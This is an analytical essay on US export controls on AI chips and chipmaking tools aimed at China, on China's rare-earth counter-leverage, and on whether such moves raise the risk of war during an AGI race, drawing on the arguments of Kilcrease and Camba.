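Of the four technology-denial campaigns, Kilcrease rates only the AI and chip controls since 2020 a success. The Cold War controls and the campaign against Huawei and its rival ZTE had mixed results, and the controls on Russia failed. The success rating is based on short-term, narrow measures. The best evidence concerns chipmaking machines. On an optimistic estimate, China's prototype EUV machine might produce working chips by 2030, by which time replacing ASML's machines would have taken China more than a decade.

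AI development also showed signs of delay. Camba reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent postponed major training runs. Smuggling covered only part of the shortfall. Camba cites a median estimate that traders smuggled about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, or 6 to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity.

Sceptics point to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone whose Chinese-made chip was more advanced than the controls should have allowed, and to DeepSeek's success in 2025. Kilcrease replies that Chinese companies would probably have progressed faster with legal access to American technology. This is likely, but no one can observe how they would have done without the controls. Both breakthroughs also depended partly on gaps in the rules. SMIC made the phone's chip with stockpiled equipment and with machines just below the legal limits, and DeepSeek had powerful American chips. Neither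 case shows that tighter controls would have failed.

Enforcement was weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to enforce controls on China and Russia at once on a nearly flat budget, and a single illegal shipment of AI chips was often worth more than twice what the bureau spent on enforcement in a year. Exercises rarely include weak enforcement, and a player who assumes a ban works perfectly will overestimate both how useful and how threatening it is.

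The harder question is whether the controls pushed China toward self-reliance. Supporters say Beijing was already committed to making its own chips, as its Made in China 2025 plan showed. Critics answer that private Chinese companies still preferred better American products until the controls took that choice away. Companies that expect to be cut off have good reason to work with Chinese toolmakers and software firms, which learn from the experience. Industry sources told Kilcrease about a surge of new Chinese companies in the same markets that serve as American chokepoints. Selling H200s to China hasn't reversed this, because Beijing now restricts foreign technology too.

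Critics also feared that American chip companies, which get nearly a third of their revenue from China, would have less to spend on research. So far their research spending has held up, thanks to the AI boom.

A ban might slow China until 2030 and leave it more independent afterwards, in which case both sides of this argument would be right, but about different years. If so, the self-reliance that critics consider the great failure of the controls may have helped to keep the peace by giving Beijing a reason to wait. That reason holds only if the AI race is still undecided in 2030. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would arrive in 2027, they would no longer have reason to wait for a domestic chip industry that matures three years later.

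### Whose chokepoint is stronger

Camba's case for the staying power of American chip controls rests partly on an earlier dispute over minerals. After China and Japan clashed in 2010, rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by finding other suppliers. Mineral bans also hurt Chinese manufacturers. When disrupted shipments tightened supply in August 2025, the Chinese price of a key magnet material rose by about 40%. Some buyers have prepared. Hyundai and Kia, for example, hold about a year's stock of rare earths and magnets.

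Kilcrease doubts that the United States would necessarily win an all-out economic war. China dominates ordinary chip production, chip packaging and electronics assembly, and it could withhold all three. In October 2025, the threat of losing rare earths forced Washington to suspend a major export control within weeks.

Narrower controls have also caused damage. In the eight months before April 2025, China sent the United States 333 tons of yttrium, which protects jet engine turbines from heat. FDD reports that China sent only 17 tons afterwards, and that aerospace manufacturers began rationing yttrium.

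Camba and Kilcrease disagree less than they seem to, because Camba asks whose leverage would last, while Kilcrease asks what leverage can achieve. In a crisis over AGI, speed matters more than Camba's argument allows. Refineries that open in the early 2030s would not help an American president facing a magnet shortage this month. Camba also concedes that the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, will be the slowest to replace. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that both are among the seven rare earths that still need Chinese licences.

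But China's leverage has won only limited concessions. Washington suspended a new rule under pressure from Beijing but kept its 2022 chip controls. The H200 decision came soon after Busan, but no public evidence shows that it was part of the deal, and Camba interprets it as a way of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American products. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Xi gained more than Trump from their three meetings in 2026, though much of that gain was in standing.

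Beijing has also kept its threat alive by granting suspensions of a year and then two months, without suffering all the harm that carrying it out would bring. This is broadly consistent with the model of temporary mineral restrictions. Kilcrease concludes that the United States should keep future technology denial below the level that would provoke a strong Chinese response. This advice is sensible if Washington can tell where that level is. Officials might reasonably have expected a smaller reaction to the affiliates rule, which was a technical change to an existing list.

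### Why four years without war prove little

No war followed any of the eight moves in the table. But if each had carried a 5% chance of war, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that none of them led to one. Yet a president who heard that the next export rule carried a 5% risk of war with China would probably not sign it. The moves also weren't independent, since the same two leaders made most of the recent ones and both wanted a trade deal.

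Some effects of the 2022 chip controls may not have appeared yet. Japan's oil began running out in the first week of the embargo, whereas chip controls work gradually, because each generation of Chinese AI systems has less computing power than it might have had. If Chinese leaders ever conclude that China cannot make up the loss, the controls could contribute to a conflict so much later that nobody would see it as a response to them.

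The biggest difference from the games is that neither government behaved as if AGI were months away. Washington allowed H200 sales to China and left DeepSeek off the Entity List to protect a trade truce. Beijing discouraged purchases of American chips to help a domestic chip industry that would take years to mature.

Official language has started to sound more like the games. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the restricted hardware as "super intelligence" chips. But the rule's 90-day grace period for existing sales doesn't suggest an emergency.
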